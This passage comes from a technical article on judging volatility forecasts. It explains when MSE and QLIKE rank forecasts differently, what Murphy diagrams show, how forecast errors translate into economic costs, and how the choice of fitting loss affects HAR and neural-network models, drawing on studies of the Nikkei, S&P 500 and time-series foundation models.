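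In the lopsided simulation with a tail index of 1.5, subsampling reduced false rejections from 18% to 8% with 1,000 days and to 5% with 100,000. With an index of 1.1, it still rejected half the time with 1,000 days, presumably because many blocks contained no extreme value. If the loss difference has no finite mean, neither the subsampling test nor the standard test can reliably detect a difference.

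The correction can change conclusions about real forecasts. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting a threshold that the daily loss on the Korean won against the dollar should exceed 5% of the time. In the standard test, over 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025, one GARCH-based method was significantly better than all nine others. With subsampling, the simple rolling-window forecasts were no longer significantly worse than any of the more complex methods. The loss function in this comparison grows only in proportion to the error, so heavy tails can matter even when errors are not squared.

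### Finding out which days drive a result

A plot of the running total of dₜ shows when one forecast gained its advantage. A steady slope means the advantage came from many days, while a single jump means it came from one event. For A and B under MSE, the line falls by 0.25 a day and then jumps by 87. Under QLIKE, it falls by 0.07 a day and rises once by 0.41.

Gains measured with QLIKE can still be concentrated in a short period. In *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, 2020 accounted for 76.5% of the benefit from longer training histories but only about 15% of the dates. The effect did not depend entirely on the pandemic, since smaller benefits remained after 2020, but the full-period average is a poor guide to the benefit in an ordinary year.

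A lasting change in the forecasts' relative accuracy also affects the test. The usual standard error measures variation around a constant mean loss difference, so it treats such a change as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study tests of average accuracy when this mean can change. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, use averages over short rolling windows, which can also show when one forecast was better.

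Another check is to recalculate the average and the DM statistic after removing the one, five and ten days with the largest absolute loss differences. Removing one day reverses the MSE ranking of A and B but leaves the QLIKE ranking unchanged. The official score should still use the full sample, because leaving out extreme outcomes favours forecasts that are too low.

Splitting the sample into calm and turbulent periods can show whether a model is better in both. The split should use information available before each day, such as the previous day's VIX or the average of the two forecasts. Splitting by the outcome favours forecasts that are too high in the turbulent group. For example, if the true variance is always 1 and returns are normal, the 5% of days with the largest squared returns have an average squared return of 5.6. On those days, a constant forecast of 5.6 would beat the correct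 forecast of 1 under both MSE and QLIKE.

To show that relative accuracy depends on volatility, the researcher has to test whether the average loss difference varies between the groups. A significant difference in only one group is not enough, because the turbulent group usually has fewer days and noisier losses. Trying several dividing lines and reporting the most striking one would exaggerate the evidence. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan's *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence* offers a test that treats the dividing line as unknown, which requires different critical values from the usual ±1.96.

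## When mean-squared error and QLIKE disagree, which should be believed?

The true variance scores best under both MSE and QLIKE, but the two losses can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. In the example of a hundred days with one spike, forecaster B had the lower MSE and forecaster A had the lower QLIKE, even though the proxy was perfect. A significance test can show that one of these gaps is too large to be due to chance, but it can't show which loss to use.

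The two losses disagree because MSE weights all forecast errors equally, while QLIKE weights them in proportion to 1/h². A was better on calm days, when both forecasts were near 1, and B was better on the spike, when both were near 10. Relative to calm days, QLIKE therefore gives B's advantage about a hundredth of the weight that MSE does.

### When the rankings must agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives three conditions under which MSE ranks two forecasts the same way as every other loss that targets the mean. One forecaster must know everything the other knows. Both forecasts must be free of estimation error. Both models must be correctly specified, so that each forecast equals the expected outcome given what that forecaster knows.

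The Bregman form of these losses, φ(σ̂²) − φ(h) − φ′(h)(σ̂² − h) with φ convex, shows why the conditions are enough. If a forecast is correct given the forecaster's information, its errors are unpredictable and the last term averages zero. That leaves

expected loss = E[φ(σ̂²)] − E[φ(h)]

The first part is the same for both forecasters. The better-informed forecaster's predictions have the same average as the other's but are more spread out, and spreading numbers out raises the average of any convex function. The better-informed forecaster therefore scores better whichever φ we choose.

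If any of the three conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton illustrates a failure of the first with two forecasters who receive different signals, one about ordinary variation and one about rare crises. In a version for volatility, the variance is normally 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and on one day in a hundred a crisis adds 10. The first forecaster knows the ordinary level in advance but never knows whether a crisis is coming, so the best predictions are 0.6 and 1.6. The second knows only whether a crisis is coming, and predicts 11 if it is and 1 if it isn't.

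| | Knows the ordinary level | Knows about crises |
|---|---|---|
| Expected MSE | 0.99 | **0.25** |
| Expected QLIKE | **0.098** | 0.142 |

Both forecasters use their information perfectly and the proxy has no noise, yet the two losses rank them in opposite orders, and more data would not change either ranking.

Estimation error has a similar effect. Patton simulated a persistent series resembling American inflation or bond yields. He compared a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, with the correct model estimated from the latest 100 observations. The random walk had the lower squared error although it was the wrong model, but the estimated model did better under losses that give much more weight to large values.

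Every volatility model has estimated parameters, and probably none is correctly specified. Patton concludes that sensitivity to the loss is "the norm, not the exception", and that anyone who commissions forecasts should announce the exact loss in advance. Reporting an average over several losses doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a real advantage under the loss that matters to the user.

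### Checking every valid loss at once

A Murphy diagram shows whether a ranking depends on the loss. Werner Ehm and colleagues introduced these diagrams in 2016 and named them after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. They start from a very simple loss with a threshold θ:

S(θ) = |σ̂² − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the proxy, and 0 otherwise

Every proxy-robust loss is a weighted sum of these simple losses over all thresholds, apart from terms that don't affect the ranking. MSE gives every threshold a weight of 2, while QLIKE gives threshold θ a weight of 1/θ². The diagram plots each forecast's average S(θ) against θ. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast does at least as well under every proxy-robust loss. If the curves cross, each forecast scores better under some of these losses.

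The simple loss S(θ) also has a financial meaning for a variance swap, a contract that pays the realised variance minus an agreed strike θ. Suppose a trader buys the swap whenever the forecast is above θ and otherwise does nothing. The trader earns exactly S(θ) less than someone who knew the outcome in advance.

Two forecasts have different values of S(θ) only on days when one is above θ and the other below. On those days the higher forecast does better if the proxy averages more than θ, and the lower one does better if the proxy averages less. A threshold of 1.25 separates A and B on the 99 calm days, when the variance is 1, so A does better. A threshold of 10 separates them only on the day of the spike, when the variance is 25, so B does better.

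The curves therefore cross, and the ranking of the two forecasts depends on the choice of loss. Within Patton's one-parameter family, where b is 0 for MSE and −2 for QLIKE, the ranking reverses when b is about −0.6. Unlike the two average losses, the diagram also shows how much evidence supports each forecast, with A's advantage coming from 99 days and B's from one.

Real curves are noisy, and comparing them at hundreds of thresholds means running hundreds of significance tests. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that cover a range of losses, including the thresholds of a Murphy diagram. In their simulations, these tests remained reliable in samples of realistic size, while existing methods became unreliable as the number of parameter values grew.

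### IBM, 1993–2003

Patton found a disagreement of this kind when applying the theory of proxy-robust losses to IBM shares, an application that the published version of 2011 retains. The data run from January 1993 to December 2003. After using the first 272 days to start the RiskMetrics forecasts, Patton compared them with the 60-day rolling window over the next 2,500 days. The proxies were the squared daily return and realised variance from 65-minute, 15-minute and five-minute returns. (Sixty-five minutes divide the New York trading day into six equal parts.)

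Under MSE, the rolling window had the lower average loss, but the difference was not significant with any proxy. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics had the lower average loss, and the difference was significant at the 5% level with all three intraday proxies and at the 10% level with squared returns. Patton also tried three other members of the family (b = 1, −1 and −5), and none gave a significant difference.

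These results conflict less than the averages suggest. The QLIKE result is reasonable evidence that RiskMetrics has the lower expected QLIKE, but the MSE result is compatible with either forecast having the lower expected MSE. Someone who cares about QLIKE can therefore choose RiskMetrics with some confidence, while someone who cares about MSE learns little from ten years of data. The four proxies measure the same days, so they are not four independent confirmations.

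Mean-squared error and QLIKE could still rank the two forecasts differently in an unlimited sample. Mincer–Zarnowitz tests rejected the optimality of both forecasts, so Patton's conditions for agreement do not hold here.

### The case against using only proxy-robust losses

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common use of only proxy-robust losses. They show that two such losses can produce completely contradictory rankings, and propose two likelihood-based losses that are outlier-resistant but not exactly proxy-robust. One uses a t distribution for daily returns, and the other uses an F distribution for realised variance. They also accept squared error on the logarithm of realised variance.

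To see what a t-based loss does, write y for the return and ν for the degrees of freedom. Deriving the loss from the density, as we did for QLIKE, gives

log h + (ν + 1) log(1 + y²/((ν − 2)h))

The return now appears inside a logarithm, so one extreme day can't dominate a comparison. If ν is 6 and the forecasts are 1 and 1.5, the lower forecast is better by 0.41 on a day when the price doesn't move. On a day with a large move, the higher forecast is better, but always by less than 2.43. One large move can therefore offset at most six days with no move. Under QLIKE, the higher forecast is better by 7.9 after a 5% move and by 33 after a 10% move.

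This resistance to spikes is useful, particularly when only a few years of daily returns are available. But there are still two good arguments for proxy-robust losses.

First, the new losses don't remove the disagreement. They weight errors differently, so their rankings can conflict with those of MSE and QLIKE, just as the rankings from those two can conflict with each other. If the objection to proxy-robust losses is that they rank imperfect forecasts differently, it also applies to any larger set of losses.

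The second is that a t-based loss ranks the true variance first only if its assumption about the tails is right. As shown earlier, if the loss assumes six degrees of freedom but returns are normal, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 15% too high. Estimating the degrees of freedom from the data would reduce this bias, but the loss function would then differ from one asset to the next. Under MSE and QLIKE, a forecaster who knows the true variance gets the best expected score by reporting it.

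The critique is still right that proxy-robustness alone is not enough to choose a loss. When the forecasts have similar average levels, a 15% bias may do less harm than a single spike.

### The Nikkei 225

Studies from the past two years show two reasons why the measures disagree. *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (Chang, 2025) used 1,848 days of Japanese data from January 2010 to July 2017 and tested one-day forecasts on roughly the last quarter of those days. It compared GARCH, GJR (in which falls in price raise variance more than rises do), EGARCH and several versions of realised EGARCH, which adds one or more measures of the previous day's variance. One of those measures, the realised range, sums squared high–low ranges over five-minute intervals.

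The proxy was realised variance, corrected for trading noise and scaled up to cover the hours when the exchange is closed. The table gives results for models re-estimated on all past data.

| Model | MSE | Rank | QLIKE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGARCH | 11.71 | 1 | 0.303 | 4 |
| GJR | 12.41 | 2 | 0.320 | 6 |
| GARCH | 13.00 | 3 | 0.341 | 7 |
| Realised EGARCH, squared return | 13.19 | 4 | 0.317 | 5 |
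| Realised EGARCH, RV and realised range | 13.49 | 5 | 0.279 | 1 |
| Realised EGARCH, RV | 14.09 | 6 | 0.290 | 3 |
| Realised EGARCH, realised range | 14.32 | 7 | 0.279 | 2 |

MSE and QLIKE rank the models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The three models that use intraday data rank in the top three by QLIKE and the bottom three by MSE.

Chang attributes EGARCH's low MSE to the sensitivity of MSE to volatility spikes, and a second set of results supports this. When Chang re-estimated the models on a rolling window instead of all past data, the forecasts tended to overshoot at the most volatile moments. These few large overshoots raised the MSE of the model with realised variance from 14.09 to 16.35 but barely changed its QLIKE, which went from 0.2898 to 0.2905.

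Chang also reports the likelihood of the daily returns under each model, which is equivalent to QLIKE with the squared return as the proxy. Ranking by likelihood puts the same four models first, in the same order. The QLIKE ranking therefore doesn't depend on the choice of proxy, although it may still depend on the period. Chang reports no significance tests, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

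QLIKE is the better guide here for a user who wants good forecasts on most days. MSE is still useful because it showed that the intraday models overreact in turmoil, which someone who has to trade on those forecasts would need to know.

### Foundation models and forecasts that are all too low

The disagreement in the other study comes mostly from the average level of the forecasts. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compares nine foundation models with eight econometric models, including HAR and Log-HAR, a HAR model fitted to the logarithm of volatility. Foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields, and they can forecast a new series without further training. The data cover 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with the share data running from 2015 to January 2026.

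The table gives average losses over the 50 assets for some of the models, as percentage differences from Log-HAR. Negative numbers are better.

| Model | MSE, 1 day | QLIKE, 1 day | MSE, 22 days | QLIKE, 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers | −0.2% | −2% | −7% | −2% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −2.4% | −1% | −5% | +16% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | −1.4% | +6% | −3% | +19% |
| Moirai 2.0 | −1.2% | +4% | −2% | +27% |
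| HAR | +0.3% | 0% | +23% | +7% |

All four foundation models beat Log-HAR, the standard econometric model, at both horizons by MSE, but only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the nine models, clearly does so by QLIKE. Whether most of the foundation models appear to have overtaken Log-HAR therefore depends on which loss is used.

Brini computes MSE on the volatility scale, so this is not purely a disagreement between two proxy-robust losses. As in Zhao and Qiao's study, the squared volatility forecasts that enter QLIKE are too low. On average, the realised variance exceeded the squared forecast by 3% to 72%, depending on the model and horizon. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai were at a further disadvantage because Brini approximated their mean forecast by averaging nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. That leaves out the upper tail, which contributes much of a skewed variable's mean.

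A proportional shortfall of this kind can change a ranking. If the true variance is always k times the forecast, expected QLIKE rises by k − log k − 1. The increase is 0.0004 when k is 1.03 and 0.18 when k is 1.72. Chronos-Bolt's 22-day QLIKE was about 0.10 higher than Log-HAR's, so differences in level could account for much of the gap.

Brini checked this by multiplying each model's variance forecasts by the average ratio of realised to forecast variance over its own past forecasts, using only information available at the time. After this correction, Tiny Time Mixers no longer beat Log-HAR one day or one week ahead, though it remained the most accurate model a month ahead. Its advantage at the shorter horizons therefore came mostly from having less bias in the level of its forecasts, rather than from following changes in volatility more closely.

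Whether to correct the level depends on the purpose of the comparison. An investor who will use the forecasts as the model produces them should score them without correction, and QLIKE's penalty for the shortfall is then appropriate. A researcher who wants to know which model contains more information about future volatility should correct the level first. If MSE and QLIKE agree after the correction, their original disagreement came from the level of the forecasts, which can be fixed by multiplying them by a constant.

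A model's ranking can depend as much on the sample period as on the loss function. Before March 2020, the HAR variants that separate out price jumps or upward and downward moves had the lowest QLIKE at every horizon. Afterwards they were among the least accurate models one day and one week ahead.

### What forecast errors cost

If the curves in a Murphy diagram really do cross, statistics can't settle which forecast is better, because that depends on how much different errors hurt the user. We can work out roughly which loss function comes closest to measuring that harm for three kinds of user.

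Consider first a trader in variance swaps who takes larger positions when the forecast is further from the strike θ. Suppose the position is h − θ, and the trader subtracts half its square from the profit as a charge for risk. The result is

(h − θ)(σ̂² − θ) − ½(h − θ)² = ½(σ̂² − θ)² − ½(σ̂² − h)²

The first term on the right is the same for every forecast, so the trader does best with the forecast that has the lowest MSE. MSE is the right score for this trader, even during spikes, because a variance swap pays far more when variance is high.

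The argument depends on charging the same amount for a given position in calm and turbulent markets, which is unrealistic because the pay-off is much less certain in turmoil. If the charge also grows with θ², the trader takes smaller positions when the strike is high, and the score becomes the squared error divided by θ², which weights proportional errors about equally at all levels, as QLIKE does. An option trader who buys or sells a fixed amount has a different loss, similar to the simple loss S(θ) with the market's implied variance as the threshold. An error then loses money only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the market price.

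The second user is an investor who wants constant volatility. Brini measures the value of forecasts for someone who aims for 20% a year and reduces the position when the forecast rises. With the study's assumptions about returns and risk aversion, a perfect forecast is worth 4% of wealth a year. If r is realised variance divided by the variance forecast, an imperfect forecast is worth less by

4% × (1 − √r)²

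This depends only on the ratio r, as QLIKE does. For small errors, the loss in per cent a year is about twice the QLIKE, so Log-HAR's one-day QLIKE of 0.194 would imply a loss of about 39 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) a year, close to the 46 that Brini reports.

The third user is a risk manager who sets a limit that the portfolio's loss should exceed on one day in a hundred. A standard score for such limits, where lower is better, is 0.01 times the limit plus any loss beyond it. If returns are normally distributed, we can calculate how much an error in the variance forecast raises the expected score.

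The table compares the three users with MSE and QLIKE. The first column is the loss from forecasting half the true variance divided by the loss from forecasting double. The second is the factor by which losses grow when the variance and the forecast are both 25 times as large.

| | Cost of half ÷ cost of double | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.25 | 625 |
| QLIKE | 1.6 | 1 |
| Variance trader, fixed risk charge | 0.25 | 625 |
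| Constant-volatility investor | 2.0 | 1 |
| Risk manager, 1% loss limit | 1.7 | 5 |

QLIKE reflects the costs of forecast errors to the investor and the risk manager much more closely than MSE does. It penalizes low forecasts more heavily than high ones, which is about right for both users. The risk manager's costs grow in proportion to volatility, so for this user QLIKE gives spikes somewhat too little weight and MSE gives them far too much.

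### A and B as investment advisers

Forecasters A and B show what this means in money. Over their hundred days, the constant-volatility investor would have the following results.

| | Using A | Using B |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the position, calm days | 20% | 16% |
| Volatility of the position, day of the spike | 33% | 29% |
| Loss compared with perfect forecasts, basis points a year | 1.8 | 14.1 |

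Both forecasters leave the investor with too much risk on the day of the spike, though B leaves slightly less. But B also keeps the position too small on the other 99 days, which hurts the investor far more over the whole period. The investor should therefore choose A, which QLIKE ranks higher, while the variance trader with a fixed risk charge should choose B, which MSE ranks higher.

The investor's formula is not quite proxy-robust, because it contains the square root of realised variance. The forecast that scores best under it is above the true variance, by about 12% if the logarithm of realised variance has the conditional variance of 0.47 estimated earlier for the S&P 500. Economic measures can therefore also favour forecasts that are too high, and a model may appear valuable partly for that reason.

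### Do better scores lead to better results?

Trading costs can overturn a ranking that both losses support. At the daily horizon in Brini's study, Tiny Time Mixers gained about 2 basis points a year over Log-HAR before costs. When the investor paid the full bid–ask spread on every trade, the gain rose to about 21 basis points, mainly because the Tiny Time Mixers forecasts changed less from day to day and so required less trading. The investor traded about 24 times total wealth a year with them, compared with 29 times with Log-HAR.

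The small Chronos-Bolt model did 4 basis points worse than Log-HAR before trading costs and 22 better after them. Following even perfect one-day forecasts meant trading 73 times total wealth a year, and the costs reduced the forecasts' value from 4% to about 1.6%, less than Log-HAR's 2.6%. Neither MSE nor QLIKE measures how much a forecast jumps around. Trading more slowly can reduce the problem, and when the position moved only 15% of the way to its target each day, Chronos-Bolt was again behind Log-HAR.

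Evidence from other uses is mixed. *Forecast comparison of volatility models and their combinations for the FTSE 100*, a dissertation that compares 74 models, concludes from earlier work that even large improvements in statistical losses rarely lead to better risk management or portfolios. It argues that researchers should measure performance in those applications directly.

*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* did so and found the opposite pattern. It forecast daily variance for 1,078 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 between 1993 and 2019. By the usual statistical measures, it was hard to beat the benchmark models significantly and unambiguously. But when the study used the forecasts to trade straddles, small improvements in accuracy led to economically significant gains in returns. (A straddle combines a call and a put option on the same share, and pays off if the price moves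 far in either direction.)

One reason may be that the strategy ranks companies by the gap between forecast and implied volatility. An error that raises or lowers every company's gap equally doesn't change the ranking, though it could greatly affect MSE or QLIKE. A small improvement in the ranking might hardly affect the average loss but still change which options the strategy buys.

However, the gains are less certain than they look, because the study calculates returns from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Its filters allow the spread between those prices to be as much as half the midpoint. At that spread, buying a straddle and selling it the next day would cost half its value, so a strategy that trades daily could lose its whole advantage.

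## Should a model be fitted with the loss it is judged by?

A researcher uses a loss function at least twice, first to fit a model's coefficients to past data and then to score its forecasts. Spikes distort fitting for the same reason that they distort scoring. Take forecaster A from the hundred-day example, who predicted 1 on the 99 calm days and 9 on the spike, when the true variances were 1 and 25. Suppose a researcher wants to improve these forecasts by multiplying all of them by one constant, c. The calm days call for c = 1 and the spike for c = 2.8. Least squares gives

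c = Σhσ̂² / Σh² = (99 + 225) / (99 + 81) = 1.80

One day has moved the multiplier so far that the refitted forecasts are 80% too high on the other 99.

A HAR model fitted to raw realised variance has the same weakness. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the forecast errors, weighted by each predictor in turn, sum to zero. Both the errors and the predictors are large in the days after a spike, so a few weeks of data can determine coefficients that the model uses for years.

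### What each way of fitting estimates

Weighted least squares multiplies each squared error by a weight, usually one that is small when volatility is high. A common choice is 1/F, where F is the forecast from a first, unweighted fit. Fitting by QLIKE goes further in the same direction. If F is linear in the predictors x, the QLIKE coefficients satisfy

Σ (RV − F) x / F² = 0

which is the condition for weighted least squares with weights of 1/F². Weights of 1/F correspond in the same way to the member of Patton's family with b = −1. All these methods still aim at the conditional mean, because the weights depend only on what the forecaster knew in advance.

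Fitting to log variance targets the mean of the logarithm instead. The table shows the multiplier c that each method gives for A's forecasts and for those of a forecaster who predicted 1 on all hundred days, missing the spike.

| Fitting method | Spike partly foreseen (9) | Spike not foreseen (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Weighted least squares, 1/F | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| QLIKE | 1.02 | 1.24 |
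| Least squares on logs | 1.01 | 1.03 |

As in scoring, weighting helps only when the forecast has already risen. When it hasn't, the first three methods all give 1.24, the average variance. Only the log fit stays nearly unchanged, but its estimate of 1.03 is well below that average.

### Converting a log forecast back to a variance

Suppose a model forecasts log variance as m, and the actual log variance is m + e, where e is normal with mean zero and variance s². The expected variance is then

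E[exp(m + e)] = exp(m + s²/2)

so exp(m), the obvious conversion, is too low by the factor exp(s²/2). It is the median of the variance instead of its mean. With s² = 0.25 the factor is exp(0.125), or about 1.13, and the uncorrected forecast is 12% below the mean. The table gives the expected losses with and without the correction.

| | QLIKE | MSE, expected variance 1 | MSE, expected variance 25 |
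|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.125 | 0.284 | 178 |
| Uncorrected | 0.133 | 0.298 | 186 |

Omitting the correction raises QLIKE by 0.008 on every day, calm or turbulent. It raises MSE by 0.014 on the calm day and by 8.6 on the turbulent one, so almost all of the increase in MSE comes from crises.

The formula requires normal errors and a constant s². If s² is 0.15 in calm markets and 0.6 in turmoil, the right factors are 1.08 and 1.35, and a single factor in between will be wrong in both. Smearing, a method Naihua Duan proposed in 1983, does not assume normality. It multiplies exp(m) by the average of exp(e) over past forecast errors, which is the average ratio of outcome to uncorrected forecast.

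*Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* points out that the average ratio used for smearing is also the multiplier that minimises QLIKE over the past forecasts. A smeared log model's response to the predictors therefore comes from minimising squared log errors, and its overall level comes from minimising QLIKE. For the forecaster who missed the spike, the log fit gave 1.03 and the smearing factor is 1.20, so their product is again 1.24.

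### Refitting the HAR model

Clements and Preve tested how much the fitting method matters when the model stays the same. They used realised variance for the S&P 500 from April 1997 to August 2013, and for the Dow Jones and the German DAX from March 2000 to November 2016. They refitted each model on a rolling window of 1,000 days and scored the forecasts by QLIKE. The table shows QLIKE for the S&P 500 relative to a HAR model fitted by ordinary least squares. HARQ extends HAR by giving yesterday's realised variance less weight when it is measured imprecisely.

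| Model and fitting method | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, least squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HARQ, least squares | 0.996 | 0.955 | 1.031 |
| HAR, least absolute errors | 0.969 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| HAR, weights 1/F | 0.898 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| HAR, weights 1/RV | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| HAR on logs | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| HAR on fourth roots | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.838 |

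The weighted and transformed fits in the table reduced QLIKE by 10% to 19%, far more than the extra terms in HARQ did. Least absolute errors reduced it by 3% to 12%. Across all three indices, the best weighting scheme reduced it by 3% to 24%. The 90% model confidence set for the S&P 500 never included either of the models fitted by ordinary least squares. A better estimation method could also make up for worse data. At 22 days, a weighted HAR model built from daily highs and lows had an 11% lower QLIKE than the ordinary HAR built from intraday returns, although at one day it was 10% worse.

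Clements and Preve converted the log forecasts back to variances by multiplying by exp(s²/2). For fourth roots, they used a⁴ + 6a²v + 3v², which is the expected variance if the root is normal with mean a and variance v. Neither transformation was clearly better than weighting, and at the five-day horizon the confidence set excluded both when all the methods were compared together. An unweighted fit to logs already gives equal weight to equal proportional errors, so the similar results are not surprising.

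Weights of 1/RV did best overall but are harder to justify. As Clements and Preve define them, they depend on the same day's outcome, which changes the target. Minimising the expected value of (RV − F)²/RV gives the harmonic mean of RV, which is 22% below the ordinary mean if log errors are normal with s² = 0.25. Least absolute errors, which also beat ordinary least squares, estimates the median, and this is below the mean too. Both methods may have done better because the ordinary forecasts were too high for years after 2008, while the crisis was still in the estimation window, and a lower target offset this. Weights of 1/F did almost as well one day ahead without changing the target.

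### Separating the fitting loss from the score

Clements and Preve scored everything by QLIKE, so their results don't show whether a forecaster who will be judged by MSE should also abandon least squares. Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2019), in *Realized variance modeling*, varied the fitting loss and the scoring loss independently. In their view, the scoring loss depends on the user's preferences, while the fitting loss should be chosen for its results.

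They used data on 28 shares in the Dow Jones index from 2005 to 2015 and measured volatility with a version of realised variance that is robust to trading noise. They fitted each model on five years of data and tested it on the following year, repeating this six times for each share, which gives 168 combinations of share and test year. The table shows in how many of the 168 each fitting loss produced the best HAR forecasts under each score.

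| Score | Fitted by squared error on variances | On volatilities | On logs | By QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on variances | 19 | 23 | **103** | 23 |
| Squared error on volatilities | 5 | 30 | **132** | 1 |
| Squared error on logs | 0 | 15 | **153** | 0 |
| QLIKE | 25 | 31 | 34 | **78** |

Matching the two losses (the diagonal) worked best only under the log score and QLIKE. Under QLIKE the margin was small, with an average score of 1.1166 for the QLIKE fit, 1.1200 for the log fit and 1.1230 for least squares. Under MSE, the least-squares fit won only 19 times and the log fit 103 times.

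The gains under MSE were small too. The log fit reduced HAR's average MSE from 3.14 to 3.11, while fitting by QLIKE raised it to 3.32. Changing the model reduced MSE more. A model of log variance with a moving-average term, which captures a lasting effect of past shocks, had an average MSE of 2.81 to 2.96, depending on how Cipollini and colleagues fitted it.

Cipollini and colleagues attribute the results to days that are extreme compared with those around them, such as a turbulent day in a calm week. They argue that the log and QLIKE fits are less sensitive to such days because both divide the error by a power of the forecast. That explains the log fit better than the QLIKE fit. In a calm week the forecast is low, so dividing by it increases the influence of a surprise, as the second column of the multiplier table suggests. The logarithm limits that influence by shrinking the error.

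Two features of the design may have affected the MSE results. The researchers capped the three highest variances for each share, which should have helped least squares and makes its poor results more striking. But four of the six estimation periods included the autumn of 2008, and none of the test years did. Forecasts that aim below the mean, as log-fitted ones do before any correction, could have benefited from the calmer years that followed.

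### When matching helps and when it hurts

The case for matching the two losses is strongest when the model is wrong in a way that more data cannot fix. In A's record, for example, no single multiplier suits both the calm days and the spike. If that pattern continued indefinitely, with one such spike every hundred days, the least-squares multiplier of 1.80 would give an MSE of 1.41, compared with 2.51 for QLIKE's multiplier of 1.02. Someone judged by MSE should then fit by least squares, even though it makes the forecasts much too high on most days.

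The case against is that fitting with the loss used for judging may give estimates too imprecise to use. If a hundred-day sample contained no spike, one spike or two, least squares would give multipliers of 1.00, 1.80 and 2.11, while QLIKE would give 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04. Suppose the model is correct, so that realised variance equals c times the forecast times random noise. Suppose also that the noise has the same variance every day and that log forecasts are normally distributed with standard deviation S. In long samples, least squares then needs exp(4S²) times as many days as QLIKE to estimate c equally well, which is 2.7 times as many if S = 0.5 and 55 times if S = 1. Least squares with weights of 1/F needs only exp(S²) times as many, or 1.3 and 2.7. Because QLIKE and least squares estimate the same c here, fitting with QLIKE gives better forecasts even when they are judged by MSE.

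Dumitrescu and Hansen (2012) present a general theory in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*. They warn that fitting a model with a different loss from the one it is judged by can seriously degrade its forecasts, and note that using the same loss for both usually leads to the ideal parameter value as the sample grows. But they also show that maximum likelihood, which uses the whole distribution of the data, performs best out of sample and can be vastly better than matching the losses. In a later draft, Hansen and Dumitrescu (2013) add that maximum likelihood suffers when the assumed distribution is wrong.

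For volatility, the choice of fitting loss therefore depends on whether calm and turbulent days follow the same proportional rule. If they do, a fit that gives them similar weight uses the data better. If they do not, the user has to decide which days the model should get right, and does so by choosing the score.

### Training neural networks by QLIKE

Machine-learning models have many more coefficients than HAR, so noise in the fit should matter more for them. Many researchers still train and score them with the same loss. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026), for instance, fits its models by MSE and calls scoring them by MSE a "logical continuation".

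In *HARNet*, Reisenhofer, Bayer and Hautsch (2022) compared three training losses on a small neural network that can start out as an exact copy of a fitted HAR model, so any change in its test error comes from the training. They trained it on four years of realised variance and tested it on the following year, fifteen times for each of three stock indices. When the starting HAR model was fitted by ordinary least squares, training by MSE left the test MSE almost unchanged. Training by QLIKE reduced the test QLIKE considerably and the test MSE by a small but consistent amount. As in Cipollini and colleagues' study, training by MSE was not the best way to lower MSE.

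Fitting with absolute error improved its own score the most, cutting the smaller network's median test error by about 12%. Patton's theorem excludes absolute error from the proxy-robust losses, although Reisenhofer and colleagues list it as one of them. Part of the 12% improvement probably came from lowering the forecasts from the mean to the median, which would not make them better forecasts of variance.

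An earlier study advised against training with QLIKE after getting worse results with it than with MSE. Reisenhofer and colleagues traced much of the problem to the network's starting coefficients. For each index, they took one four-year period and trained the network ten times from random coefficients and ten times from the HAR fit. The table gives the median final QLIKE on the training data.

| Training data | Random start | HAR start |
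|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 2006–2009 | 5.62 | 0.161 |
| FTSE 100, 2013–2016 | 27.1 | 0.256 |
| Dow Jones, 2003–2006 | 1.54 | 0.127 |

A forecast gets a loss of about 27 when the outcome is 31 times as high, which suggests that many of the random starts ended with forecasts close to the floor. QLIKE is very steep near zero and very flat for very high forecasts, so it guides training poorly when a network's initial forecasts are far too low or far too high. Starting from a HAR fit avoids both regions.

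### Training windows and the limits of trees

The length of the training history can matter more than the training loss. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, forecast the log realised variance of 1,445 American shares with HAR and four kinds of machine-learning model. HAR was noticeably less accurate when refitted every two or five days instead of daily, and most accurate with a training window of about two and a half to four years. In the main comparison, over 2022 and most of 2023, HAR beat random forests, boosted trees and neural networks by both MSE and QLIKE. They argue that some earlier studies found machine learning superior because those studies used a badly fitted HAR, in one case fitted only once every 250 days.

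Their own comparison favors HAR, because they refitted it every day on the latest 630 days but trained the machine-learning models once, on data that ended in 2020. They did this to save computing time. For one share, 460 refits of HAR took under two seconds, while a single round of training and tuning a neural network took about 25 seconds. The results are good evidence that a carefully fitted HAR is hard to beat without much more computation, but they do not show how the other models would perform with equally recent data.

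The same study found that the best way to fit HAR depended on the score. For each version, the table shows the percentage of shares for which the 95% model confidence set included it, and its average losses. The MSE is on the log scale.

| HAR fitted by | In the set, MSE | In the set, QLIKE | Average MSE | Average QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
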